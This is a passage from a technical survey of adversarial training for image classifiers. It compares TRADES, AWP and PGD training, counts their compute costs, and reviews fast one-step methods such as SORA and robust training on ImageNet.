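| PGD training to AT-AWP | WRN-28-4, no extra images | −0.38 | +1.95 |
| PGD training to AT-AWP | WRN-34-10, no extra images | +0.39 | +1.67 |
| TRADES to TRADES-AWP | WRN-34-10, no extra images | +0.71 | +3.09 |
| No generated images to 1 million | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | +6.58 | +8.98 |
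| 1 million generated images to 20 million | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | +0.04 | +0.92 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images, 400 epochs | +0.86 | +2.19 |
| 400 epochs to 2,400 | WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images | +1.31 | +3.62 |
| 400 epochs to 800 | WRN-28-10, no generated images | −0.81 | −1.44 |

The first million generated images have by far the largest effect. The choice between PGD training and TRADES affects robust accuracy less than any other change of method, although the effect depends on β. Ye and colleagues measured a drop of 1.6 points at β = 3 and a gain of 0.8 points at β = 9. Refining the TRADES loss also makes little difference once there is plenty of data. With 20 million generated images, the decoupled KL loss of Cui and colleagues scored about 0.4 points higher than TRADES under AutoAttack and 0.3 points lower on clean images.

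These gains are not additive. Longer training improves robust accuracy when generated images are used, but lowers it without them because of robust overfitting. Experiments that vary the number of generated images show that these images also provide much of the benefit that AWP otherwise would. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for WRN-28-10 after 400 epochs.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
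|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |

With 500,000 generated images, robust accuracy no longer falls late in training, even without weight perturbation. This is consistent with AWP's small gain in robust self-training. AWP still gives one of the larger gains available when training on only the original 50,000 images. None of these comparisons included AWP with millions of generated images, so its benefit there is unknown.

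The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. When Wang, Pang and colleagues reduced the generator's steps per image from 20 to 5, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. With 10 steps, it was 62.81%. According to Wu, Song and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 leader had slightly better images than the earlier recipe, six times as many of them, a somewhat larger network and 10,000 epochs of training. Its three-point lead over the WRN-70-16 therefore has several possible causes.

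At this scale, training works almost as well without real images. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with PGD-40. Its robust accuracy was 73.77% with 90% generated images, 73.56% with only generated images, and 56.85% with only real images. Robust overfitting probably lowered the real-only figure, since they always tested the last checkpoint.

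The best β again depends on the data. On WRN-28-10 with one million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at β = 5, and raising β to 8 lowered clean accuracy by 0.87 points without improving accuracy under AutoAttack. For the smaller vision transformer with 50 million images, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at β = 3. Lowering β to 2 reduced it by only 0.09 points and raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.21%.

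### Why baselines differ between papers

Developers of most new methods train small networks on the original images and compare the results with PGD training, TRADES or AWP, rather than competing with the leaders. Three papers from 2026 report the baselines below, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second. The first, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), introduces A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. The AWP figures for PreAct ResNet-18 come from Wang and colleagues' RAAT paper.

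| Source | Network | Baseline | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD training | 85.04% / 44.28% | 59.26% / 21.26% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.02% / 46.98% | 59.02% / 23.05% |
| Wang and colleagues (RAAT) | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| Wang and colleagues (RAAT) | PreAct ResNet-18 | AWP | 81.11% / 50.09% | 54.10% / 25.16% |
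| Ye and colleagues | WRN-28-4 | PGD training | 83.00% / 49.12% | 53.69% / 24.42% |
| Ye and colleagues | WRN-28-4 | AT-AWP | 82.62% / 51.07% | 53.96% / 25.78% |

The two TRADES baselines on ResNet-18 differ by more than four points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On WRN-34-10, robust accuracy varies by almost six points. Gonçalves and colleagues report 86.39% clean accuracy and 49.33% under AutoAttack for TRADES, while RobustBench lists 84.92% and 53.08%. Huang and colleagues list a baseline for the same architecture, also without generated images, at 84.62% and 55.27%.

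The causes include β, weight decay, the training schedule and the choice of checkpoint. Gonçalves and colleagues train for 100 epochs and lower the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, whereas the TRADES code stops at epoch 76. A model from the end of the longer run may have started to overfit. Their higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy would also be consistent with a lower β.

A3's gains over TRADES are hard to judge because the baselines were weak. Adding A3 to TRADES on WRN-34-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.33% to 51.41%, which is still below the original TRADES model. On ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 46.98% to 49.27%, about the same as the 49.14% that Pang, Lin and colleagues got from plain TRADES. The matched comparison is good evidence that A3 helps under those settings, but not that it beats well-tuned TRADES.

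The choice of attack can also exaggerate a gain. With PGD training on ResNet-18, A3 added 9.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20 but 3.0 under AutoAttack. ExGrad, the method of Ye and colleagues, updates the weights with a mixture of the gradients from clean images, attacked images and AWP. In one setting on WRN-34-10, it scored 3.3 points higher than AWP under PGD-20 but 0.9 points lower under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a more conservative setting beat AWP by 3.84 points in clean accuracy and 1.75 points under AutoAttack.

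*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) describes robustness results as highly sensitive to experimental details of this kind. Its benchmark fixes the architectures and attacks and averages each method's results over four kinds of image augmentation. Several methods with higher robust accuracy were worse at assigning low confidence to their wrong answers, which matters if a model is meant to pass doubtful images to a person. RobustBench's accuracy figures do not measure this ability.

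## Counting the cost of training

Each weight update in TRADES follows an attack of about ten steps, and each step takes about two thirds as much computation as an entire update in ordinary training. Counting passes through the network therefore gives an estimate of a run's total computation before it starts.

### Passes through the network

A forward pass computes the network's output for a batch of images. A backward pass computes gradients and takes about twice as much work, because each layer does two large multiplications instead of one. One gives the gradient for the layer's input, which is used to compute gradients in the previous layer, and the other gives the gradient for the layer's own weights. An attack changes only the image, so it can skip the multiplication for the weights.

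One unit is the compute needed for a forward pass on one batch. A full backward pass takes 2 units, and a backward pass that computes only the image gradient takes 1. An ordinary update takes 1 + 2 = 3 units.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran PyTorch's operation counter on a TRADES loop with ten attack steps. It came to 27 times the work of one forward pass, which they break down as follows:

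- 1 unit for the clean prediction that the attack tries to move away from
- 20 units for the ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the image
- 2 units for the forward passes on the clean and attacked images in the loss
- 4 units for the full backward pass through both

TRADES therefore needs 9 times as much computation per update as ordinary training.

The same arithmetic extends to other methods. PGD adversarial training has no clean images in its loss, so it takes 20 + 3 = 23 units. AWP needs one more gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, which adds 3 units to PGD training and 6 to TRADES. The table lists the units per update for K attack steps. Apart from ordinary training and TRADES at ten steps, the figures are estimates from this arithmetic, and they leave out data loading, the optimiser and the copying of weights.

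| Method | Units | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PGD training | 2K + 3 | 13 | 23 | 43 |
| AT-AWP | 2K + 6 | 16 | 26 | 46 |
| TRADES | 2K + 7 | 17 | 27 | 47 |
| TRADES-AWP | 2K + 13 | 23 | 33 | 53 |

With a 10-step attack, TRADES-AWP takes 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. The attack accounts for most of the compute in every robust method, so going from 10 to 20 steps increases the compute for TRADES by 74%, while adding AWP increases it by 22%.

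AWP's default of a single weight step is sensible because more steps add computation for almost the same robust accuracy. Five weight steps would raise AT-AWP from 26 units to 38, and ten would raise it to 53. Alternating twice between attacking the images and perturbing the weights would take 49 units.

### Why the overhead of AWP varies

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that AWP adds about 8% to the time of PGD training. The count gives 3/23, or 13%. One likely reason for the difference is that attack code often computes the weight gradients too and then discards them. This unnecessary work raises each attack step from 2 units to 3, so PGD training takes 33 units, and the 3 units AWP adds are a smaller share of that total, 3/33 or 9%.

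The weight perturbation takes up a larger share of training compute in TRADES-AWP than in PGD training with AWP. Its gradient covers both clean and attacked images, so it takes twice as much compute as in PGD training, while the attack takes nearly the same amount.

The published TRADES code also wastes computation by recalculating the clean prediction at every attack step, when once per attack is enough. This adds nine forward passes and raises the total computation from 27 units to 36, or 12 times that of ordinary training.

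| Method, ten steps | Attack skips weight gradients | Attack computes them |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 23 | 33 |
| AT-AWP | 26 (+13%) | 36 (+9%) |
| TRADES, clean prediction computed once | 27 | 37 |
| TRADES-AWP, clean prediction computed once | 33 (+22%) | 43 (+16%) |
| TRADES, clean prediction repeated | 36 | 46 |
| TRADES-AWP, clean prediction repeated | 42 (+17%) | 52 (+13%) |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) should add between 13% and 22% to the computation needed for TRADES training, depending on the code, so the published 8% is too low for planning a TRADES-AWP run.

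Bartoldson and colleagues point out that reusing the attack's clean prediction in the loss could save one more forward pass. This works only if the attack and the update use the same batch normalisation mode. The TRADES code runs the attack in eval mode and the update in train mode, so the two clean predictions differ.

### Measured times

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists seconds per epoch for several methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The table compares these times with the count, which assumes that attacks take ten steps (one for FGSM) and compute weight gradients, and that TRADES repeats the clean prediction. Adversarial logit pairing and MART use both clean and attacked images in the loss, but their attacks need no clean prediction.

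| Method | Units | Predicted ratio to ordinary | Seconds per epoch | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 1 | 28.1 | 1 |
| FGSM training | 6 | 2 | 53.0 | 1.9 |
| PGD training | 33 | 11 | 287.9 | 10.2 |
| MART | 36 | 12 | 314.1 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 36 | 12 | 341.2 | 12.1 |
| TRADES | 46 | 15.3 | 422.0 | 15.0 |

The fit is close for every method, which is good evidence that counting passes works as a way to estimate training time, at least when we know how the code runs. It also means that TRADES took 15 times as long as ordinary training in these tests, not 9.

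In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) trained the larger WRN-34-10 on one NVIDIA V100 with the TRADES code's default settings. Ordinary training took 3 hours 9 minutes and TRADES took 35 hours 25 minutes, or 11.2 times as long. This is close to the 12 times expected with a repeated clean prediction. Both times include one test attack after training, which makes them uncertain by about half an hour. For a small network on handwritten digits, the times were 16 minutes and 1 hour 52 minutes, a ratio of 7. Fixed overhead such as loading data probably takes up a larger share of the time there.

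TRADES was also much slower than PGD training in two other comparisons. On an A100 with ResNet-18 and batches of 128, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 0.122 seconds per batch for PGD training and 0.184 for TRADES, a ratio of 1.51, with large standard deviations of 0.045 and 0.112. For the same network, *AFD* (2024) lists 37 and 53 seconds per epoch, a ratio of 1.43. The ratio should be 1.17 if the code computes the clean prediction once, and 1.39 or 1.57 if it recomputes that prediction. Much of the measured gap therefore seems to come from repeated computation that changing a few lines of code would remove.

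Absolute times are much harder to compare than ratios. An epoch of TRADES on ResNet-18 took 53 seconds in one of these papers and 422 in another. Even the ratio to ordinary training time can be misleading on fast hardware. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch of ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D and 123.85 seconds with PGD-20, which is 6.4 times as long, whereas the count implies at least 14 times. Small images may not fully use such a card in ordinary training, in which case the extra attack steps add less time than the count implies.

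*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) plots epoch times for PGD training and TRADES at 5, 10 and 20 steps. In that comparison, BETA, which attacks every wrong class separately, was much slower than either.

Timings of AWP are scarce, and there seem to be none from 2025 or 2026. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that an epoch of PGD training takes 4.23 times as long as an epoch of FGSM training, compared with 6.57 times for AWP and 8.04 times for TRADES. By these figures, AWP takes 55% longer than PGD training. One extra gradient cannot explain so large a gap, so the programs probably differed in other ways too. The 8% figure comes from a direct comparison and fits the gradient count, so it is a better estimate of the time AWP adds to PGD training.

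### Memory

Published memory measurements for the two methods are also hard to find, but the main uses of memory are easy to estimate. A backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, so the GPU must store them until it has computed the gradients. It can discard the activations from each attack step before the next step begins, so the number of attack steps affects training time but not peak memory.

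Memory use peaks at the weight update. PGD training then stores activations for one batch, while TRADES stores them for the clean and attacked batches together. In the first group of layers in WRN-34-10, one layer's output for 128 images has 128 × 160 × 32 × 32 numbers, or 84 MB at four bytes each. The network has about ten layers with outputs of this size, ten at half this size and ten at a quarter. If the software keeps two such arrays per layer, the activations take about 2.9 GB in PGD training and 5.9 GB in TRADES.

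AWP adds little to memory use. Storing the perturbation v takes 185 MB for WRN-34-10, which has 46.2 million weights, and 45 MB for ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million. Computing v on a second copy of the network takes a few times as much. The extra gradient computation doesn't raise peak activation memory, because the program can free those activations before it starts the update.

If TRADES runs out of memory, the trainer can process each batch in two halves and add the gradients before updating the weights. This takes the same amount of computation, but batch normalisation uses statistics from 64 images instead of 128, which may change the result slightly.

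### Tuning, seeds and tests

Producing one finished model usually takes many training runs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a comparison of architectures and training methods, took about seven GPU-years on V100s, of which one went into the final results and six into prototypes, ablation studies and early results. The project fixed β at 1, on the grounds that PGD training has no equivalent setting and that tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage. This reduced the tuning effort and kept it equal between the methods, but it doesn't show how well TRADES performs at a suitable β.

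Testing a value of β or γ requires a full training run. Testing every combination of four β values and three γ values takes 12 runs. Choosing β first without AWP, then γ at that β, takes seven runs but can miss the best pair if AWP changes which β is best.

Repeating each run with several seeds multiplies the training compute again. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.16 points with three seeds per method and 0.13 with five. A gain of 0.3 points is then about 1.8 standard errors with three seeds and 2.4 with five. Supporting a claim of such a small gain takes at least five runs of each method, which many papers on WRN-34-10 don't have.

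Testing during training can add little computation. A PGD-10 test after every epoch, as in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, takes about 21,000 single-image passes if it uses 1,000 held-out images, which is 1.6% of the 1.35 million in a TRADES epoch. On 10,000 images it would take 16%. Square Attack takes far more computation, with up to 5,000 forward passes per image in AutoAttack, so testing 1,000 images could take as many passes as 3.7 epochs of training. It makes sense to run it only on the few checkpoints that might become the final model.

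The full AutoAttack takes longer, at 6.8 hours for the whole CIFAR-10 test set at the speed Melis and colleagues measured for a WRN-28-10. Bartoldson and colleagues instead evaluated the many intermediate models in their study with a 40-step PGD attack, which gives robust accuracies about one point higher. The BETA attack of Robey and colleagues was on average 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models, and its estimates were at most 0.17 points higher. Either attack is good enough for ranking candidates, but a published figure should still come from AutoAttack.

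Plotting the weight loss landscape can take longer than the training it is meant to explain. Wu and colleagues needed about two hours on an RTX 2080 Ti to plot the landscape of one PreAct ResNet-18 along one direction, and about four days to plot it along two.

### A budget for CIFAR-10

With batches of 128, CIFAR-10 training takes 391 updates per epoch. A 200-epoch run takes 78,200 updates and, with ten attack steps per update, 782,000 attack steps.

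| Method | Units per update | Units per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 0.23 million |
| PGD training | 23 | 1.80 million |
| AT-AWP | 26 | 2.03 million |
| TRADES | 27 | 2.11 million |
| TRADES-AWP | 33 | 2.58 million |

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a rule for the total number of arithmetic operations in their TRADES runs on Wide ResNets. The total is about 7,822 times the number of weights times the number of images processed, and the rule was accurate to within 1% in their data. The multiplier is large because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image. For WRN-34-10 and 200 epochs of 50,000 images, the rule gives 7,822 × 46.2 million × 10 million, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

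Training time depends on the network and the GPU. At 0.184 seconds per batch, TRADES on ResNet-18 takes 4.0 hours on an A100, and AWP should increase that to between 4.5 and 4.9 hours. For WRN-34-10 on a V100, the run by Rowe and colleagues took about 28 minutes per epoch if they kept the TRADES code's default of 76 epochs. At that rate, 200 epochs would take 93 hours, and AWP would add 12 to 21 hours.

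The number of epochs affects training computation more than AWP does. Moving from 76 epochs of TRADES to 200 epochs of TRADES-AWP multiplies the computation by 3.2, and the longer schedule alone accounts for a factor of 2.6. For the same number of epochs, AWP is worthwhile because it raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about three points and requires at most 22% more computation. Using that extra computation to train plain TRADES for more epochs would probably make robust overfitting worse.

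A small but careful project needs 11 runs:

| Stage | Runs | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES at four values of β | 4 | 8.4 million |
| TRADES-AWP at three values of γ | 3 | 7.7 million |
| Two more seeds of the chosen TRADES model | 2 | 4.2 million |
| Two more seeds of the chosen TRADES-AWP model | 2 | 5.2 million |
| All stages | 11 | 25.6 million |

This takes about 12 times as much compute as a single TRADES run and 109 times as much as an ordinary training run. That is about two days for ResNet-18 on one A100, and about 47 days for WRN-34-10 on one V100. Running AutoAttack on the best and last checkpoints of all six final models adds 12 tests, which would take about 82 hours in total at the speed measured for WRN-28-10.

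## Cheaper training and larger datasets

The attack takes 20 of the 27 units of compute in a ten-step TRADES update, where one unit is a forward pass on one batch. Faster methods save most of those 20 units by attacking less thoroughly, but the network may then learn to withstand only that weaker attack.

### Getting more out of each pass

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, as *SORA* explains. The trainer repeats this for several rounds on the same batch. With eight rounds per batch, 25 epochs need as many passes as 200 epochs of ordinary training, so adding robustness takes almost no extra compute. However, the network goes through the data only 25 times, and each perturbation is slightly out of date because the weights have changed since the attack computed it.

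YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") uses the fact that an image affects a network only through the first layer. A full backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. YOPO holds this gradient fixed for several attack steps and recomputes only the first layer, a small part of a 34-layer network. Five full passes with three of these steps each give 15 image updates for little more computation than the five passes alone. The fixed gradient becomes less accurate as the image changes, so each step is less effective than a full PGD step.

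### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step FGSM images takes 5 units per update, less than a fifth of what TRADES takes. But it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few epochs, often within one, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. *SORA* reports that a PreAct ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 averaged 69.65% under FGSM and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 83.80%, so testing on ordinary images did not reveal the failure. Robust overfitting is much slower and leaves most of the robustness intact.

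*SORA* traces the failure to the fixed size of the perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, so a network can lower its loss only at that distance and remain vulnerable to smaller perturbations. One collapsed network did well against FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but badly at 2/255, although a smaller change should be easier to withstand. At this stage, some attacked images have a lower loss than the originals, and training on them distorts the loss surface further.

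Wong, Rice and Kolter's 2020 remedy was to start FGSM from a random point, but it is unreliable. In the *SORA* tests, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.48% on PreAct ResNet-18 but 0.00% on a wide network. On a plain ResNet-18, three runs averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01, which is what one run near 42% and two at 0% would give.

N-FGSM, from 2022, adds more noise and doesn't clip the result back to within ε. It worked well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but scored only 1.90% on PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images. Halving its step size raised PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. Searching for the right setting on every new dataset soon uses up the computation that the one-step attack saves.

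### Backward smoothing and the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues proposed backward smoothing in 2020 as a better way to start a one-step attack. It picks a random direction in the network's output space, then works backwards to find a small change to the image that moves the output in that direction. The attack step starts from the changed image. The method uses the TRADES loss, and they report that it trains about three times as fast as TRADES with similar robustness.

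RobustBench lists these fast methods for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | WRN-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| YOPO | WRN-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% |
| Backward smoothing | WRN-34-10 | 85.32% | 51.12% |
| FGSM with random start | PreAct ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| GradAlign | PreAct ResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |

GradAlign is one-step training with a penalty that keeps the image gradient pointing the same way throughout the allowed box.

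Backward smoothing comes within two points of the TRADES entry's robust accuracy on the same architecture. Free training and YOPO are 11.6 and 8.3 points behind the TRADES entry, but much of that gap may be due to their age, since the old PGD entry also has only 44.04%. YOPO does no worse than the PGD entry, and free training is 2.6 points below it.

### SORA

SORA keeps the one-step attack but changes the length of the step as training goes on. Its rule comes from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p the sign of each of its entries, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Then

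$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\, g^\top p + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^\top H p$$

Computing H would be far too expensive, but two gradients are enough to estimate the curvature along p. If g′ is the gradient after a step of length α, and r is the slope there divided by the slope at the start, the loss peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

Suppose a step of 0.03 reduces the slope to 40% of its starting value. The slope then reaches zero at 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, and a longer step would overshoot the peak. If the slope has not fallen, there is no peak to overshoot and SORA uses the longest step it allows.

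An update works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the image and compute g.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step length at random between 0 and α\*, and move the value in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the result to valid pixel values, but not to within ε of the original.
4. Update the weights on this image. The same backward pass, extended by one layer, also gives g′.
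5. Use g′ to update a running average of r, and set α\* for the next batch.

The step length therefore always comes from earlier batches and slightly older weights, so it adds almost no computation. This works because the loss surface tends to deteriorate for all images at once. For stability, SORA also replaces α in the numerator with a constant 0.02 and caps α\* at 2ε, or 0.063. An average r of 0.5 gives an α\* of 0.04, and the cap applies when the average exceeds about 0.68.

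PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the same two gradients, g and g′, can serve as a warning of catastrophic overfitting. It stays fairly high in normal training and drops towards zero in catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run it began to fall around update 3,775, about 50 updates before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The KL divergence that TRADES uses responded only after they had separated.

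The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. PGD-2 and PGD-10 are PGD training with two and ten steps.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | PathMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 79.05% / 43.95% | 82.54% / 45.26% | 53.43% / 21.75% | 74.86% / 1.90% |
| SORA | 79.90% / 43.83% | 83.44% / 44.96% | 54.74% / 21.56% | 84.88% / 35.54% |
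| PGD-2 | 83.78% / 42.30% | 87.27% / 42.69% | 58.65% / 20.72% | 83.49% / 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 79.37% / 46.15% | 83.34% / 47.17% | 53.57% / 22.88% | 77.62% / 50.70% |
| TRADES | 78.45% / 46.50% | 80.43% / 47.77% | 55.42% / 22.77% | 75.25% / 48.28% |

On the CIFAR datasets, SORA matches N-FGSM in robust accuracy and is one to three points below TRADES. Its adaptive step can't be the reason it does well on CIFAR-10, because α\* stayed at the cap for nearly the whole run. On PathMNIST the step kept changing, and removing the adaptive rule cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%.

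On PathMNIST, single-step SORA is 12.7 points less robust than TRADES and 5.3 points less robust than PGD-2, which takes 7 units per update compared with SORA's 5. A second attack step seems worth the extra computation on a dataset of this kind. With a plain ResNet-18, however, TRADES scored 18.64% on clean PathMNIST images and exactly the same under every attack, as would happen if the network gave every image the same class.

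On Tiny ImageNet with a wide network, SORA had 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM had 16.58%, although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. *SORA* describes its method as the only fast one that matches or beats the best in every setting, which is too generous if judged by robust accuracy. SORA led N-FGSM by 18.56% to 15.52% in a single run on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. The researchers lacked the resources for a run on the full ImageNet.

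### Adding TRADES or AWP to a cheap attack

The methods above change how the attack finds its image, so most of them could in principle work with another loss. Backward smoothing already uses TRADES, and YOPO has been tried with it. Free training could also use the TRADES loss, because the clean cross-entropy doesn't depend on the attacked image, so one backward pass through the whole loss gives the right direction for both the attack and the weight update. SORA's rule would probably need a new constant, since 0.02 suits cross-entropy, and KL divergence has different curvature.

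The price of the additions changes, however. TRADES and AWP add a fixed amount of work per update, and that amount looms larger when the attack is short. These figures use the same formulas as the ten-step estimates:

| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| AT-AWP | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| TRADES | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| TRADES-AWP | 15 | 17 | 19 |

AWP adds 13% to PGD training with ten steps and 60% with one. TRADES takes 17% more than PGD training with ten steps and 80% more with one. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report smaller increases of 8% with ten steps and 30% with one, apparently because they count only one extra forward pass.

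Catastrophic overfitting and the gradient masking in unstable TRADES runs are both problems with how the loss changes with the image. AWP did not stop the gradient masking, so there is no strong reason to expect it to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Anyone who combines AWP with a one-step attack should test checkpoints with PGD and Square Attack from the start.

### From Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet

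Zhang and colleagues presented TRADES as a method that scales to large datasets, citing results on Tiny ImageNet. Their TRADES-based entry won first place among nearly 2,000 submissions to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The mean perturbation needed to fool their model was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

TRADES's win in the challenge is weak evidence of how it would perform on ImageNet or under the threat model used in its other evaluations. Attackers saw only the predicted labels, not the gradients, and the judges measured perturbations with the ℓ2 norm. The challenge used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. The full ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224×224.

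An ImageNet epoch therefore has 25.6 times as many images as a CIFAR-10 epoch. Each image also has 49 times as many pixels, but that ratio overstates the difference in computation because ImageNet networks shrink the image in their first layers, whereas a Wide ResNet processes CIFAR images at full resolution for a third of its depth. Published operation counts are a better guide, although they follow different conventions. Debenedetti and colleagues give 10.5 billion operations per image for WRN-28-10, counting a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses a tool that counts the pair as one, which would put WRN-28-10 at 5.25 billion.

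| ImageNet network | Operations per image | Ratio to WRN-28-10 | Compute per epoch, relative to WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 billion | 0.78 | 20 times |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4.5 billion | 0.86 | 22 times |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 16.0 billion | 3.05 | 78 times |

ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, used here in a small (T) and a large (B) size. ConvStem replaces its first layer. Multiplying by pixels would have given 1,254 times, which is 57 times too high for ConvNeXt-T.

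The factors are about a fifth lower relative to WRN-34-10. TRADES took about 28 minutes per CIFAR-10 epoch on that network with one V100. At the same speed, an ImageNet epoch on ConvNeXt-T would take around eight hours, and 100 epochs about 33 days. One run is feasible on eight GPUs, but a sweep over β and γ with several seeds is much less so.

### How people train robust ImageNet models

ImageNet researchers cut the training attack to between one and three steps and usually halve ε to 4/255. Singh and colleagues mostly used two steps of Auto-PGD, an attack from AutoAttack that adjusts its step size as it runs. When they trained ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem for 50 epochs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points on this network and 0.14 on the large one. Their whole study took around 20,000 A100 GPU-hours, equivalent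 to over three months on one of the eight-GPU machines they used.

The training attack still has to be strong enough for the network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of a transformer called XCiT with one-step attacks. The largest was less robust than the medium one, with 46.14% accuracy against 51.50% under the first part of AutoAttack. Training the largest with two-step attacks fixed this, and it reached 47.60% under the full AutoAttack.

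The starting point and the training images made a bigger difference than the number of steps. Singh and colleagues began from a network that already classified clean ImageNet images well, because adversarial training from random weights can fail completely on ImageNet. They then added heavy augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images. Here is the effect on the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, with each row adding to the one before:

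| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Pretrained start | 69.4% | 41.6% |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% |

Their attempt to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed when it didn't start from pretrained weights. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found much less benefit from pretraining, with a Swin-B transformer doing about as well from scratch as after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. The two results may be compatible if pretraining mainly saves time, since the gains in the table come from short runs.

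Very short training saves compute but loses too much robust accuracy to be worthwhile. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) cut training to ten epochs with a five-step attack, and its ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, reached 34.62% under AutoAttack even with the paper's own improvements. Singh and colleagues reached 50.02% with the same architecture, using a two-step attack and 50 epochs, though their recipe required two and a half times as many passes per image and differed in other ways.

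Singh and colleagues' best model, a ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, has 75.18% clean accuracy and 56.28% under AutoAttack. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* reports 62.3% for the larger Swin-L. In 2024 the AdvXL project trained a giant transformer on DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion images, and reported beating the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points.

These figures are not comparable with CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. A ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, trained for 250 epochs at 4/255, had a robust accuracy of 56.1% at 4/255 but 30.4% at 8/255. Another copy, trained for 50 epochs at 4/255 and then for 25 at 8/255, reached only 33.2% at 8/255. The drop in clean accuracy is similar to the drop on CIFAR-10. Bunzel found that 30 robust ImageNet models had an average clean accuracy of 73.12%, 8.52 points below ordinary models of the same architectures.

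#### Which loss they use

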